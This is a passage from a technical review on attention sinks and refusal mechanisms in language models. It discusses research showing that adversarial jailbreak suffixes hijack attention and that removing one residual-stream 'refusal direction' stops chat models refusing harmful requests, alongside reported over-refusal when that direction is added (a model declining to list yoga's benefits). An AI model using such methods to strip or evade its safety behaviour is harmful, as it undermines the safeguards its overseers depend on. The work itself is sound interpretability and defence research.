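The normalisation step before each layer helps explain how a vector with a very large magnitude can have very little content. Llama models divide a token's vector by its root mean square, a measure of the typical size of its entries. If one number in a vector of 4,096 is 2,000 and the rest are around 0.2, the root mean square is about 31, so the large number becomes 64 and the others shrink to about 0.006. Without the large number, the others would have been about 1. The token's original content is therefore more than 150 times weaker, and the layer receives nearly the same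 vector whatever that content was.

### What counts as a sink

Almost every head gives the first token some attention, so researchers need a cut-off. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the attention that a head gives the first token from all T positions in a text:

α(h) = (1/T) Σ_i A_i1

A head has a sink if α exceeds a threshold ε, and a model's sink rate is the share of its heads with a sink. Gu and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, but acknowledged that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. By this measure, the sink rate is 92.5% for Llama-2-7B and 99.0% for Llama-3-8B.

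Text length matters because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few have little choice. If a head spreads its attention evenly, position i gives the first token a weight of 1/i, and so

α = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see gives the first token an average of 0.52 of its attention in a text of four tokens, 0.34 in a text of eight and 0.07 in a text of 64. At a threshold of 0.3, such a head would count as having a sink in the two shorter texts. Raising the threshold excludes these heads, but it also makes the sink rate more sensitive to text length. A head that passes at 0.3 isn't necessarily idle, because it may give as much as 70% of its attention to other tokens.

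Su and colleagues describe another rule, which counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than τ times the average for all tokens, with τ as high as 1,000. In a single head, each of the L tokens in a text distributes one unit of attention, so the average total is always 1 and no token can receive more than L. With τ at 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore can't contain a sink, and a token in a 2,048-token text would need about 49% of all attention to count as one. For a 64-token text, Gu and colleagues' cut-off corresponds to a τ of only about 19.

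The high sink rate in Llama-3-8B also makes it less likely that Srivastava and Panda's Safety Attention Score picks out heads that merely attend to the first token. If the score had included that token, nearly all of the model's 1,024 heads should have scored above 0.3, unless the sink is much weaker in their longer prompts. But the lowest of their top 20 heads scored 0.23, so they may have left the first token out in practice.

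### How a sink forms in GPT-2

The most detailed account of how a model produces a sink concerns GPT-2, a 2019 model, in its smallest version with 124 million parameters. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, start from the way a head computes its scores. It turns token i into a query and token j into a key, and multiplies the two. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector b, the query bias, to every query. Leaving out terms that cancel in the softmax, the score is

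s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) + b · (W_K x_j)

The second term doesn't depend on i, so it raises or lowers token j's score by the same amount for every token that can attend to it. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this term was unusually large for the first token. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, and the first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with three very large coordinates. The key matrix W_K then maps those coordinates onto a direction close to b.

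They tested this account on 300 passages of prose, maths and code, each 40 tokens long. The table gives the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first position, across all heads in eight of the model's 12 layers.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
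| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed signals instead | 0.557 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Disconnect the keys from the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Disconnect them from three random coordinates | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's identity but keep its position | 0.561 |

Perfectly even attention would give about 0.034, so changing the processed position signal removes the sink completely. The controls are convincing, especially the last row, which rules out the first word's identity as the cause. The evidence for the other parts is weaker. Ran-Milo and colleagues call each one necessary, but 45% of the attention remains without the query bias and 65% remains when the keys can't read the large coordinates. They acknowledge that other, unidentified parts must contribute.

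Ran-Milo and colleagues cite other teams' findings of sinks in models without query biases, models without feed-forward networks and models without position vectors, so none of these parts is essential to sinks in general. For example, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters and found a sink rate of 18.2% with Llama's usual position encoding and 20.4% with no explicit encoding. A method that removes the sink from GPT-2 may therefore have no effect on the sink in Llama.

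### How a sink forms in Llama

In the larger Llama models, the first token seems to stand out because it has nothing before it to attend to. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller Llama-3.2 models. A later token's attention output is an average over several different vectors, which partly cancel, while the first token's output comes from itself alone. Peng and colleagues model this by assuming that all value vectors have length 1 and share a common component of size a. If a token gives weight p_j to each token j, the expected squared length of its attention output is

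a² + (1 − a²) Σ_j p_j²

The first token can attend only to itself, so its single attention weight is 1 and the squared length is 1. If a is 0.5 and another token spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, which gives a length of 0.57. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the 65th. The feed-forward networks in the first two layers then amplify the first token's signal into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text.

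The length difference is only modest evidence, since the second token already measures 0.82. Peng and colleagues argue that the first token's signal also has a more consistent direction. They cite stronger causal evidence from Li and colleagues (2026), who stopped a mid-text token from attending to anything before it. That token became a sink, but just lengthening a token's vector did not produce one.

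Many models place a special marker at the start of every text, and Peng and colleagues tested whether the sink depends on it. Removing the marker from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the sink rate from 93.7% to 89.4%. Nearly all of the loss was in the first two layers, and from the third layer on the rate was about 95% with or without the marker. In Mistral-7B, removing the marker cut the rate from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of recent ones, but they leave a detailed test to future work. Two models of similar size can both have strong sinks but depend on different cues to produce them.

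Training data can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in second or third place in every training text, the sink formed there instead of on the first token. In their small models, sinks emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into pre-training. Later training to follow instructions barely changed the sink rate, which was 92.5% in the base version of Llama-2-7B and 92.9% in the chat version. Refusal training therefore didn't create the sinks in this model, though it could have changed how the model uses them.

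### Models with another way to write nothing

If heads use sinks because softmax forces them to attend to something, removing that constraint should make sinks unnecessary. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without requiring the weights to sum to 1. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the sink rate fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, and text prediction was only slightly worse. When they made the sigmoid weights sum to 1 in a smaller model, the sinks returned.

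Other designs keep softmax but add an escape route. One adds a learned number b′ to the denominator:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (b′ + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

With b′ = 148, the four irrelevant words in the opening example would again get about 0.0066 each, and the rest of the attention would not go to any word. Gated attention instead multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input, so the head can write almost nothing no matter where it attends. Su and colleagues report that one such gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

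Several open-weight models had adopted these designs by April 2026. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gates, and GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash use a learned term in the denominator. LongCat-Flash has an additional training penalty that discourages sinks and very large activations. Most refusal experiments use Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models, which have strong sinks, so their findings about sinks may not carry over to the newer designs.

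Whether a model improves doesn't seem to depend on removing its sinks. Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, varying how they handled the first token. At one learning rate, gated attention cut the sink rate from 54.1% to 0.5% and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 52.3 to 54.6. A method that reserves part of the residual stream for the first token raised the sink rate to 71.3% and also scored 54.6. Peng and colleagues conclude that forming a sink early helps training, but their three ordinary models don't support a simple link. The one with the lowest sink rate, 33.2%, had the highest average score, though it also used a different learning rate. A more cautious reading is that models benefit from a reliable way to turn down a head's output, with or without a sink.

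### An empty resting place or a carrier of information?

On one view, a sink takes up attention that a head doesn't need and contributes no content. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. They also gave each head in a small model an extra, artificial key with its value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key in 73% of heads, and the model predicted text just as well. When they gave the key a large fixed value instead, the sink mostly moved back to the first token, which suggests that training favours sinks that add little to a head's output.

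Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a sink's contribution is nearly the same for every prompt, like the constant part μ of a head's output, rather than exactly zero.

Other researchers think sinks carry information. According to one theory in Su and colleagues' survey, a model's middle layers condense the context into a few sink tokens, which later layers draw on. The first token in models like Llama can't serve this purpose, because it attends only to itself and its vector is therefore the same whatever request follows. Only a later sink, such as a full stop, a line break or part of the chat template, could hold information about the request.

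It is less clear whether later sinks do so. Those with very large activations can carry little content, because normalisation shrinks everything else in their vectors. Setting the large activations to their averages also did no harm in Llama-2-7B, where one of the affected tokens was the first full stop or line break. But that experiment left the smaller activations in place and didn't measure refusal. Tokens with little meaning of their own can carry a relevant signal. In Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, patching experiments revealed a signal about harm at a chat-template token. The researchers didn't report whether that token was also a sink.

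Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Su and colleagues use "attention sink" only for tokens that receive a lot of attention and contribute little information, which rules out informative sinks. A definition based only on an attention threshold allows for informative sinks. Studies of adversarial suffixes need this broader definition to test whether a sink carries a signal.

Even an empty sink can affect what a model does, because it competes with other tokens for attention. In the opening example, the relevant word scored 8 and the sink 5, and the head wrote 0.95. If the sink's score rose to 10, the word's share of attention would drop to 12% and the head would write only about 0.14. If that head supplied a refusal signal, raising the sink's score would weaken refusal even though the sink carried no information about harm. A researcher could separate this effect from the effect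 of the sink's content by replacing the sink's value vector with its average over many prompts while leaving the attention weights alone. The sink's content would matter if this changed the model's behaviour, but if the behaviour changed only when the weights did, the cause would be competition for attention.

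## Do jailbreaks work through attention sinks?

An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds after a harmful request to make the model less likely to refuse. A sink can weaken a head's output by drawing attention away from other tokens, so a suffix might work by creating new sinks.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) reports that suffix tokens often become sinks, much as opening markers, punctuation and chat-template tokens do. Weakening the influence of these suffix sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it raised attack success by up to 276%. The results held for several models and suffix-based attacks.

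"Up to" figures give the largest change in any condition, so the typical effect could be much smaller. They also depend on the starting rate. A rate can't rise by 276 percentage points, so the increase must be relative:

new rate = 3.76 × old rate

The attack's success rate after the largest increase can't exceed 100%, so the rate before it was at most 26.6%. The increase could have been from 25% to 94%, or from 5% to 18.8%. If the 84% reduction is also relative, it could be a fall from 50% to 8% or from 5% to 0.8%.

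The interventions both raised and lowered the attack's success, which is better evidence than either result alone. Weakening a sink might restore refusal just because any disturbance breaks the suffix, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to make an attack work better. Weakening other suffix tokens by the same amount would be a useful control.

### A gradual loss of refusal signal

The researchers trace the effect to the refusal direction, r. Sink tokens produce changes along this direction that accumulate over the layers and reduce the residual stream's alignment with refusal. Because every layer adds to the stream, the final projection on r is a sum:

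final x · r = initial x · r + Σ_l (what layer l adds) · r

Suppose the suffix sinks lower this projection by 0.1 in each of 12 layers, for a total of 1.2. Undoing the change in any one layer would directly recover only 0.1. If the model refuses when the projection is above some threshold, correcting one layer could easily leave the projection below it, and the attack would still work. Experiments on individual heads or layers could therefore miss a cause that is obvious when all the layers are corrected together.

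*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) independently supports the link to the refusal direction. It compares powerful and weak suffixes across several models and finds that average activations are closest to the refusal direction when harmful prompts have no suffix. Suffixes that push activations further from this direction are more likely to transfer, meaning they also work in settings other than the one they were made for.

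In the same study, transfer was also more likely when a suffix changed activations at right angles to the refusal direction r. A measurement along r can't detect these changes. They may affect refusal in some other way, or they may accompany a strong suffix without contributing to its success. The statistical analysis doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but it suggests that loss of alignment with r may not be the whole mechanism.

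### Content or competition?

Weakening an attention sink in the suffix could restore refusal by removing content that opposes refusal or by returning attention to the harmful request. To separate these effects, suppose a head at the end of the prompt gives 60% of its attention to a suffix token, 20% to a harmful word and 20% to the first token. If the head gave all its attention to one of these tokens, it would add −1 to the refusal signal for the suffix token, +2 for the harmful word and 0 for the first token.

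| Change to the suffix token | What the head writes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = −0.2 |
| Set its value vector to zero, keep all attention weights | 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = +0.4 |
| Block attention to it | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = +1.0 |

Zeroing the value vector removes the token's content, which raises the signal by 0.6. Blocking attention to the token does this too, but it also returns the token's share of attention to the other two tokens, so the harmful word now receives 50% and the signal rises by another 0.6. An experiment that changes only the attention weights can't separate these two effects.

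*Attention Slipping* (2025) explains jailbreaks by competition for attention. It argues that several kinds of jailbreak work by drawing the model's attention away from the unsafe request, and that two existing defences help to the extent that they restore it. The paper also proposes a new defence, which divides the matching scores for the user's prompt by a number smaller than one before the softmax, so that attention concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, lowering the divisor from 1 to 0.5 raises the top token's weight from 0.67 to 0.87.

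Sharpening increases attention to the token with the top score in each head, so it helps if that token is part of the harmful request but not if it is a suffix sink. The defence should therefore work poorly in heads where the suffix has already become the strongest sink. Researchers could test this by comparing heads with and without suffix sinks.

### Blocking the path from the suffix to the template

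A chat model's prompt normally ends with a few template tokens that close the user's message and open the model's turn. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how information from a suffix reaches these tokens. They used suffixes from GCG, a widely studied attack, and tested the path with attention knockout, a method that prevents one part of a prompt from attending to another. For a template token i and a suffix token j, it sets

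s_ij = −∞, so exp(s_ij) = 0 and A_ij = 0

The softmax then redistributes the missing attention among the remaining tokens. Other tokens can still attend to the suffix, but the template tokens can no longer do so directly. If the model refuses again, the attack depended on that direct path. Knockout doesn't show whether the attack worked through the suffix's content or its competition for attention, because it removes both, as in the last row of the table above.

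Ben-Tov and colleagues also used activation patching, which can test whether activations from a successful jailbreak are enough to carry its effect into another run. They conclude that the attack relies on a "shallow, critical mechanism" based on the flow of information from the suffix to the final template tokens, the last positions the model processes before it starts its answer. This fits the early patching experiments in Llama-2-7b-chat, where a refusal signal appeared at a template token.

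To find out how strongly a suffix controls the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate a dominance score. The basic idea is to split what attention writes at a token into contributions from different parts of the prompt. For a part T, such as the suffix, the contribution at position i is

c_T = Σ_(j in T) A_ij W_OV x_j

and a simple measure of its share in the total output is

share_T = (c_T · output_i) / ‖output_i‖²

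If the suffix contributes (3, 0) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, 2), the total is (4, 2). The suffix's share is 12/20, or 60%, and the rest has 40%. Shares always add up to 100%, but one part's share can exceed 100% if another part pulls in the opposite direction. Unlike an attention weight, this kind of measure accounts for the vector a token writes, so a token with 90% of the attention and a value vector close to zero would have almost no share.

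GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens to an unusual degree, which is why Ben-Tov and colleagues call them attention hijackers. More universal suffixes, meaning those that worked on more unseen harmful requests, tended to be more dominant. In layer 20 of Gemma 2, the Spearman correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no monotonic relationship. Squaring 0.55 gives 0.30, so dominance in that layer accounts for about 30% of the variation in the universality ranking.

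A plausible reason for the relationship is that the request matters less when the suffix determines more of what the template tokens receive. But most of the variation remains unexplained, and a string could dominate the template tokens without opposing refusal, as a long passage about gardening might. The suffix's contribution along the refusal direction might therefore predict universality better than its overall share.

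Suppressing the flow inside the model provides more direct evidence. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this and reduced the attack's success by about 60% to 84% across their tests. The model lost little of its usefulness, which makes it less likely that the intervention had simply damaged it. Some attacks still succeeded, so either the suppression was incomplete or some suffixes worked in another way.

### Are these tokens really sinks?

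Both papers find that suffix tokens have an unusual influence on later tokens, and that reducing this influence makes attacks less successful. They may describe the same mechanism, but one starts with tokens that receive a lot of attention, and the other with a part of the prompt that contributes a lot to the output. These can be different tokens. For example, a token with 20% of a head's attention and a value vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 1, while a sink with 90% of the attention and a value vector of length 0.05 contributes a vector of length 0.045.

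Calling these tokens sinks also seems contradictory. A classical sink contributes almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, so it could weaken refusal only by competing for attention. But the sink paper reports changes along the refusal direction, and Ben-Tov and colleagues find that the suffix supplies an unusually large part of what the template tokens receive. A token that contributes this much would not count as a sink under Su and colleagues' narrower definition.

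*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to distinguish the two cases, although it studies vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. One kind of sink is an adaptive NOP, named after the "no operation" instruction in computing, which a head attends to in order to write nothing. The other kind, a broadcast sink, sends the same substantial update to many tokens. Their attention patterns look alike, so the researchers examined the value vectors.

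For a NOP sink, they prove a limit on how long the value vector can be. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

Suppose the sink gets 95% of the attention, the head's output has a length of at most 0.05, and the other tokens' value vectors have a length of at most V = 1. The sink's value vector can then have a length of at most about 0.105. A head that attends almost entirely to one token can therefore have a near-zero output only if that token's value vector is also close to zero.

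They trained small models on one task for each type of sink. In the first task, a head had to write nothing for some tokens and reproduce others, and it learned a sink whose value vector shrank towards zero. In the second, the model had to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position, and the sink's value vector stayed about as long as those of other tokens. Both types also appeared in DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. NOP-like sinks in its early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while sinks in deeper layers often had value vectors of the usual length.

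Interventions supported the distinction. Zeroing the value vector of a NOP-like sink changed the model's final representations very little, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value or removing attention to the sink was disruptive. For broadcast-like sinks, zeroing the value and removing attention both had substantial effects. The same tests on suffix tokens would show which kind they are:

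| Type of suffix token | Length of value vector | Zero its value | Block attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sink that competes with the request | Near zero | Attack still works | Refusal may return |
| Broadcast sink that writes against refusal | Ordinary or long | Refusal may return | Refusal may return |

Blocking attention may restore refusal in both cases, but zeroing the value vector while holding the attention weights fixed can distinguish them. Researchers should measure the value after the head's output matrix, as W_OV x_j, and also project it onto the refusal direction. Like RDSHA, the projection would miss a signal that later layers convert into the refusal direction.

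Fesser and colleagues use a second diagnostic that would be less useful here. They stack a head's outputs at all positions into a matrix and calculate its stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, or about 1.2. A value near 1 means every position received nearly the same update, as in a broadcast. But the output at a single token is a matrix with one row, which always has a stable rank of 1. A handful of template tokens would therefore give a low stable rank even if the head had broadcast nothing.

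Real sinks may also fall between the two types. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that combine text with other kinds of input, and found that sink tokens had smaller value vectors than other tokens, but that these vectors still had structure. A suffix token with a small value vector could still affect refusal if the vector pointed almost entirely against refusal and many heads attended to the token.

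In their vision experiments, Fesser and colleagues found that replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image caused a much smaller change than inserting an ordinary value, so the broadcast was largely the same for every image. A universal suffix might likewise add much the same content whatever the request. To test this, a researcher could take the suffix's value vectors from a run with one harmful request and insert them into a run with another. If the attack still worked, the content the suffix adds would not need to be tailored to the request.

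The distinction between NOP-like and broadcast-like sinks also matters for newer models designed to avoid sinks. In one vision model, adding gates reduced NOP-like sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased broadcast-like sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. If language models reacted the same way, gates would not remove the broadcast-like sinks, which seem most relevant to suffix attacks.

### When the adversarial string comes first

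The sink explanation faces a problem when the adversarial string comes before the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared successful GCG attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat with the string in each position. It measured the average attention that tokens in the attack's target answer gave to the string and to the request. When the string came at the end, it received more attention in later layers, as earlier studies had found. When it came at the beginning, attention in most layers remained on the request, but the model still complied. The paper reports the same trend in other models.

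This is strong evidence against the claim that every successful attack of this type draws the model's attention away from the request. It is also a problem for *Attention Slipping* as a general account of jailbreaks. But it doesn't refute the findings about suffixes, because the two positions allow information to travel differently.

Tokens can't attend to later ones, so a jailbreak string placed after the request can't change the vectors of the request's tokens. It can affect the answer only through its own tokens, the template tokens and the answer's tokens. A string placed before the request can change the vectors of the request's tokens directly, and it can then affect later tokens when they attend to the request. High attention to the request may therefore be part of how the attack works when the string comes first.

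The layer pattern is consistent with this explanation. Eddoubi and colleagues found that earlier layers gave more attention to a string at the beginning, while later layers mostly attended to the request. But they measured attention from the answer, so their results don't show whether the request's tokens had absorbed anything from the string. Attention knockout could test this by blocking attention from the request's tokens to the string. If the model then refused, the string's influence would have passed through the request.

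Their measure has two other limits. First, it averages attention over the tokens in each part, so a longer part can score lower even when it receives more attention in total. For example, a 20-token string that receives 0.015 per token gets 0.30 of the attention, while a 10-token request that receives 0.02 per token gets 0.20. Second, attention weights don't include the value vectors, so a string that receives little attention could still contribute a lot. Eddoubi and colleagues suggest supplementing attention with internal measures such as refusal directions.

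### A disturbed route and the place of computation

The one-way flow of attention also limits what suffix experiments can reveal about where refusal is located. Adding a suffix doesn't change the activations at the request's tokens in any layer, so anything the model has computed there about the request's harmfulness is still present when the attack succeeds. The suffix must disrupt either how the model retrieves that information at later tokens or how it then uses the information to refuse.

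Yin and colleagues' results also support this. Their harmful-salient heads kept responding to harm during successful jailbreaks, so some heads can detect harm even when the model complies. If a suffix sink stops the template tokens from receiving a refusal signal, weakening the sink will restore refusal even though the sink did not help produce that signal.

Different jailbreaks may also affect the same later computation through different earlier steps. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) extracts a vector from a model's activations on one class of jailbreak and finds that this vector can make other classes with quite different wording less effective. Effective jailbreaks also noticeably weakened the model's representation of harmfulness. The activations at the request's tokens could still be unchanged if this weakening occurs at later tokens, where the model combines the request with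 the rest of the prompt.

The shared vector doesn't prove that all these jailbreaks use one mechanism, since a change that strengthened refusal in general would also make most of them less effective. But it makes it less likely that refusal is computed in the suffix sinks themselves. Models refuse harmful requests that have no suffix, so they must already be able to refuse before a suffix creates any new sink. The template tokens are a more plausible location, because they are present in ordinary chats and can carry a signal that causes refusal. Still, blocking the path from the suffix to these tokens identifies a point where the attack can change the outcome, and the signal itself may come from heads and feed-forward layers acting on earlier tokens.

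## Is refusal carried by a direction in the residual stream rather than by particular heads?

Every head and feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can look for refusal in the stream without first identifying which components produced it. In the early experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling six heads did not stop refusal, but subtracting their average signal from the stream did, which suggested that refusal is carried in the stream rather than by those particular heads. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that removing a single direction from the stream stopped chat models from refusing.

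### From two averages to one direction

They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the user's message. For every layer and every one of these tokens, they subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average x on harmful instructions) − (average x on harmless instructions)

A model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate vectors. The researchers used another 32 instructions of each kind to pick the vector that best stopped refusal when removed and caused it when added, while changing little else.

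To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂ = r/‖r‖, and subtracted each activation's projection on it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Suppose a model's activations average (5, 5) on harmful instructions and (2, 1) on harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a projection of 7 onto r̂, so removing that component leaves (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The harmless average has a projection of 2, and removing it also leaves (0.8, −0.6). At the layer and token where r was computed, the two averages are always equal after removal, because r is the difference between them.

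Arditi and colleagues tested the direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it at every layer and every token largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

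The models remained capable after the removal. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (maths problems) changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

Removing the direction has the same weakness as zeroing a head, since 0 may not be the normal value. In the example, harmless instructions normally have a projection of 2, which removal changes to 0. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* cites a later method by Marshall and colleagues (2024) that accounts for this constant offset and distorts harmless answers less.

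### Why removal can succeed where masking fails

Suppose 100 components each supply 1% of the refusal signal, and the model refuses as long as at least half of the signal remains. Masking eight components leaves 92%, so the model still refuses. A researcher would have to mask 51 to see any change in behaviour. Removing the direction takes away all 100 contributions, so the model stops refusing.

Removing r at every layer also limits self-repair. If a later head compensates by writing more along r, the next removal erases that too, so the model could recover only by using another direction.

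Real models can be at least as robust to masking as this example. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that disabling any single head or an entire attention layer left refusal intact in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The effect of a single head in Llama-2 may still be compatible with a widely shared signal, since many of the components that write along r could depend on information from that head.

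The success of removing r therefore shows what form the refusal signal takes, but not which components produce it. Removal would stop refusal whether ten heads write along r or one head detects harm and a feed-forward layer then writes along r. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads with the largest output along r and found that these heads normally attend to the harmful instruction. An adversarial suffix drew their attention away and sharply reduced that output. This was one suffix in one small model, but it shows that refusal can depend on both a direction and particular heads, because heads can be among the components that write the direction.

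Arditi and colleagues also leave open what the direction represents. It separates harmful from harmless instructions, which the models almost always treated differently, so it could represent refusal, harm or danger, or some mixture with no simple name.

Removing r doesn't always stop refusals, as results in the same paper show. On requests from HarmBench, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time after removal when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. In the 70-billion-parameter version, adding the system prompt lowered the rate from 62.9% to 4.4%. Qwen 7B hardly changed, at 74.8% without its system prompt and 79.2% with it. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording doesn't fully explain the difference. The system prompt may activate another route to refusal in Llama-2 that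 doesn't rely on r.

### One direction or several?

The difference-of-means direction captures every average difference between two sets of prompts, including differences unrelated to refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead trained vectors to control refusal directly, with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests. These vectors controlled refusal about as well or better, with weaker side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA when intact, 52.8 with the difference-of-means direction removed and 56.7 with the trained one removed. Part of the earlier side effect therefore came from how researchers had estimated the direction.

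They then looked for whole regions of directions with the same effect. Given perpendicular vectors b_1 to b_n, a cone consists of every combination with no negative coefficients:

λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_n b_n, with every λ_i ≥ 0

Researchers found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The evidence is weaker for cones with more dimensions, because more of the 256 directions sampled from each had little effect. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

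A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Imagine a model that adds two coordinates and refuses if the total is at least 1.5. A harmful request has activations (1, 1), for a total of 2. Removing the horizontal direction leaves (0, 1) and removing the vertical one leaves (1, 0), so the total is 1 in both cases and the model complies. Removing a direction at an angle θ between them leaves

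total = 1 − sin 2θ

which is never more than 1. Every direction in the quarter-plane stops refusal, although the model's decision depends on only one number.

Wollschläger and colleagues saw a related problem in their experiments. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to r, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing one direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

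Several directions passed this test and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, and removing four had a larger effect than removing r alone. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way.

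This is good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal. It is weaker evidence for separate decisions, because independent signals can add to the same total, as the two coordinates do in the example. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

A model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because the model lacks a necessary ability, or because the question is too vague. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions differ, with those for safety refusals closer to one another than to those for missing abilities. But adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between proper and excessive refusal. The paper attributes this similarity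 to a shared core, and differences in the style of refusal to features specific to each category.

It identified these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to interpret each direction from the texts that activate it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) used the same tool on Gemma-2-9B. Disabling one set of 250 features cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusal of questions about the model itself at 100%. Disabling another set cut refusal of questions about the model to 35% but left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. Disabling random features had no effect.

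The 35% comes from matching refusal phrases. When a language model was used to classify the answers, most of the missing refusals turned out to be evasions, and only 10% of the answers had become compliant. The features behind the drop in refusals seem to control how the model words a refusal more than whether it gives the information, so these may not be two separable mechanisms.

### Recognising harm and refusing

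A model could also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for separate signals of harmfulness and refusal in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token after it.

The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. At the end of the instruction, models represented harmful requests they had accepted much like other harmful requests, and harmless requests they had refused much like other harmless ones. At the last template token, accepted requests instead resembled one another whether or not they were harmful, and so did refused ones. Deleting the template tokens also weakened refusal. In Llama-3, the refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

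The researchers then extracted a harmfulness direction from the instruction's last token and a refusal direction from the final template token. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two directions by counting refusals. They needed a task in which harmfulness and refusal would call for different answers.

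In one experiment, each request was followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For harmless requests, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction shifted the answer towards "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, pushing against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but pushing against the refusal direction did not.

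These opposite effects are strong evidence that the two directions do different things. It is less clear what the refusal direction represents, because "No" is a common way to begin a refusal and the direction may only favour negative wording. That reading is close to the researchers' description of the direction as a surface-level signal. Their result also gives a more specific answer to the question Arditi and colleagues left open. A direction taken from the template tokens probably has more to do with declining than with recognising harm.

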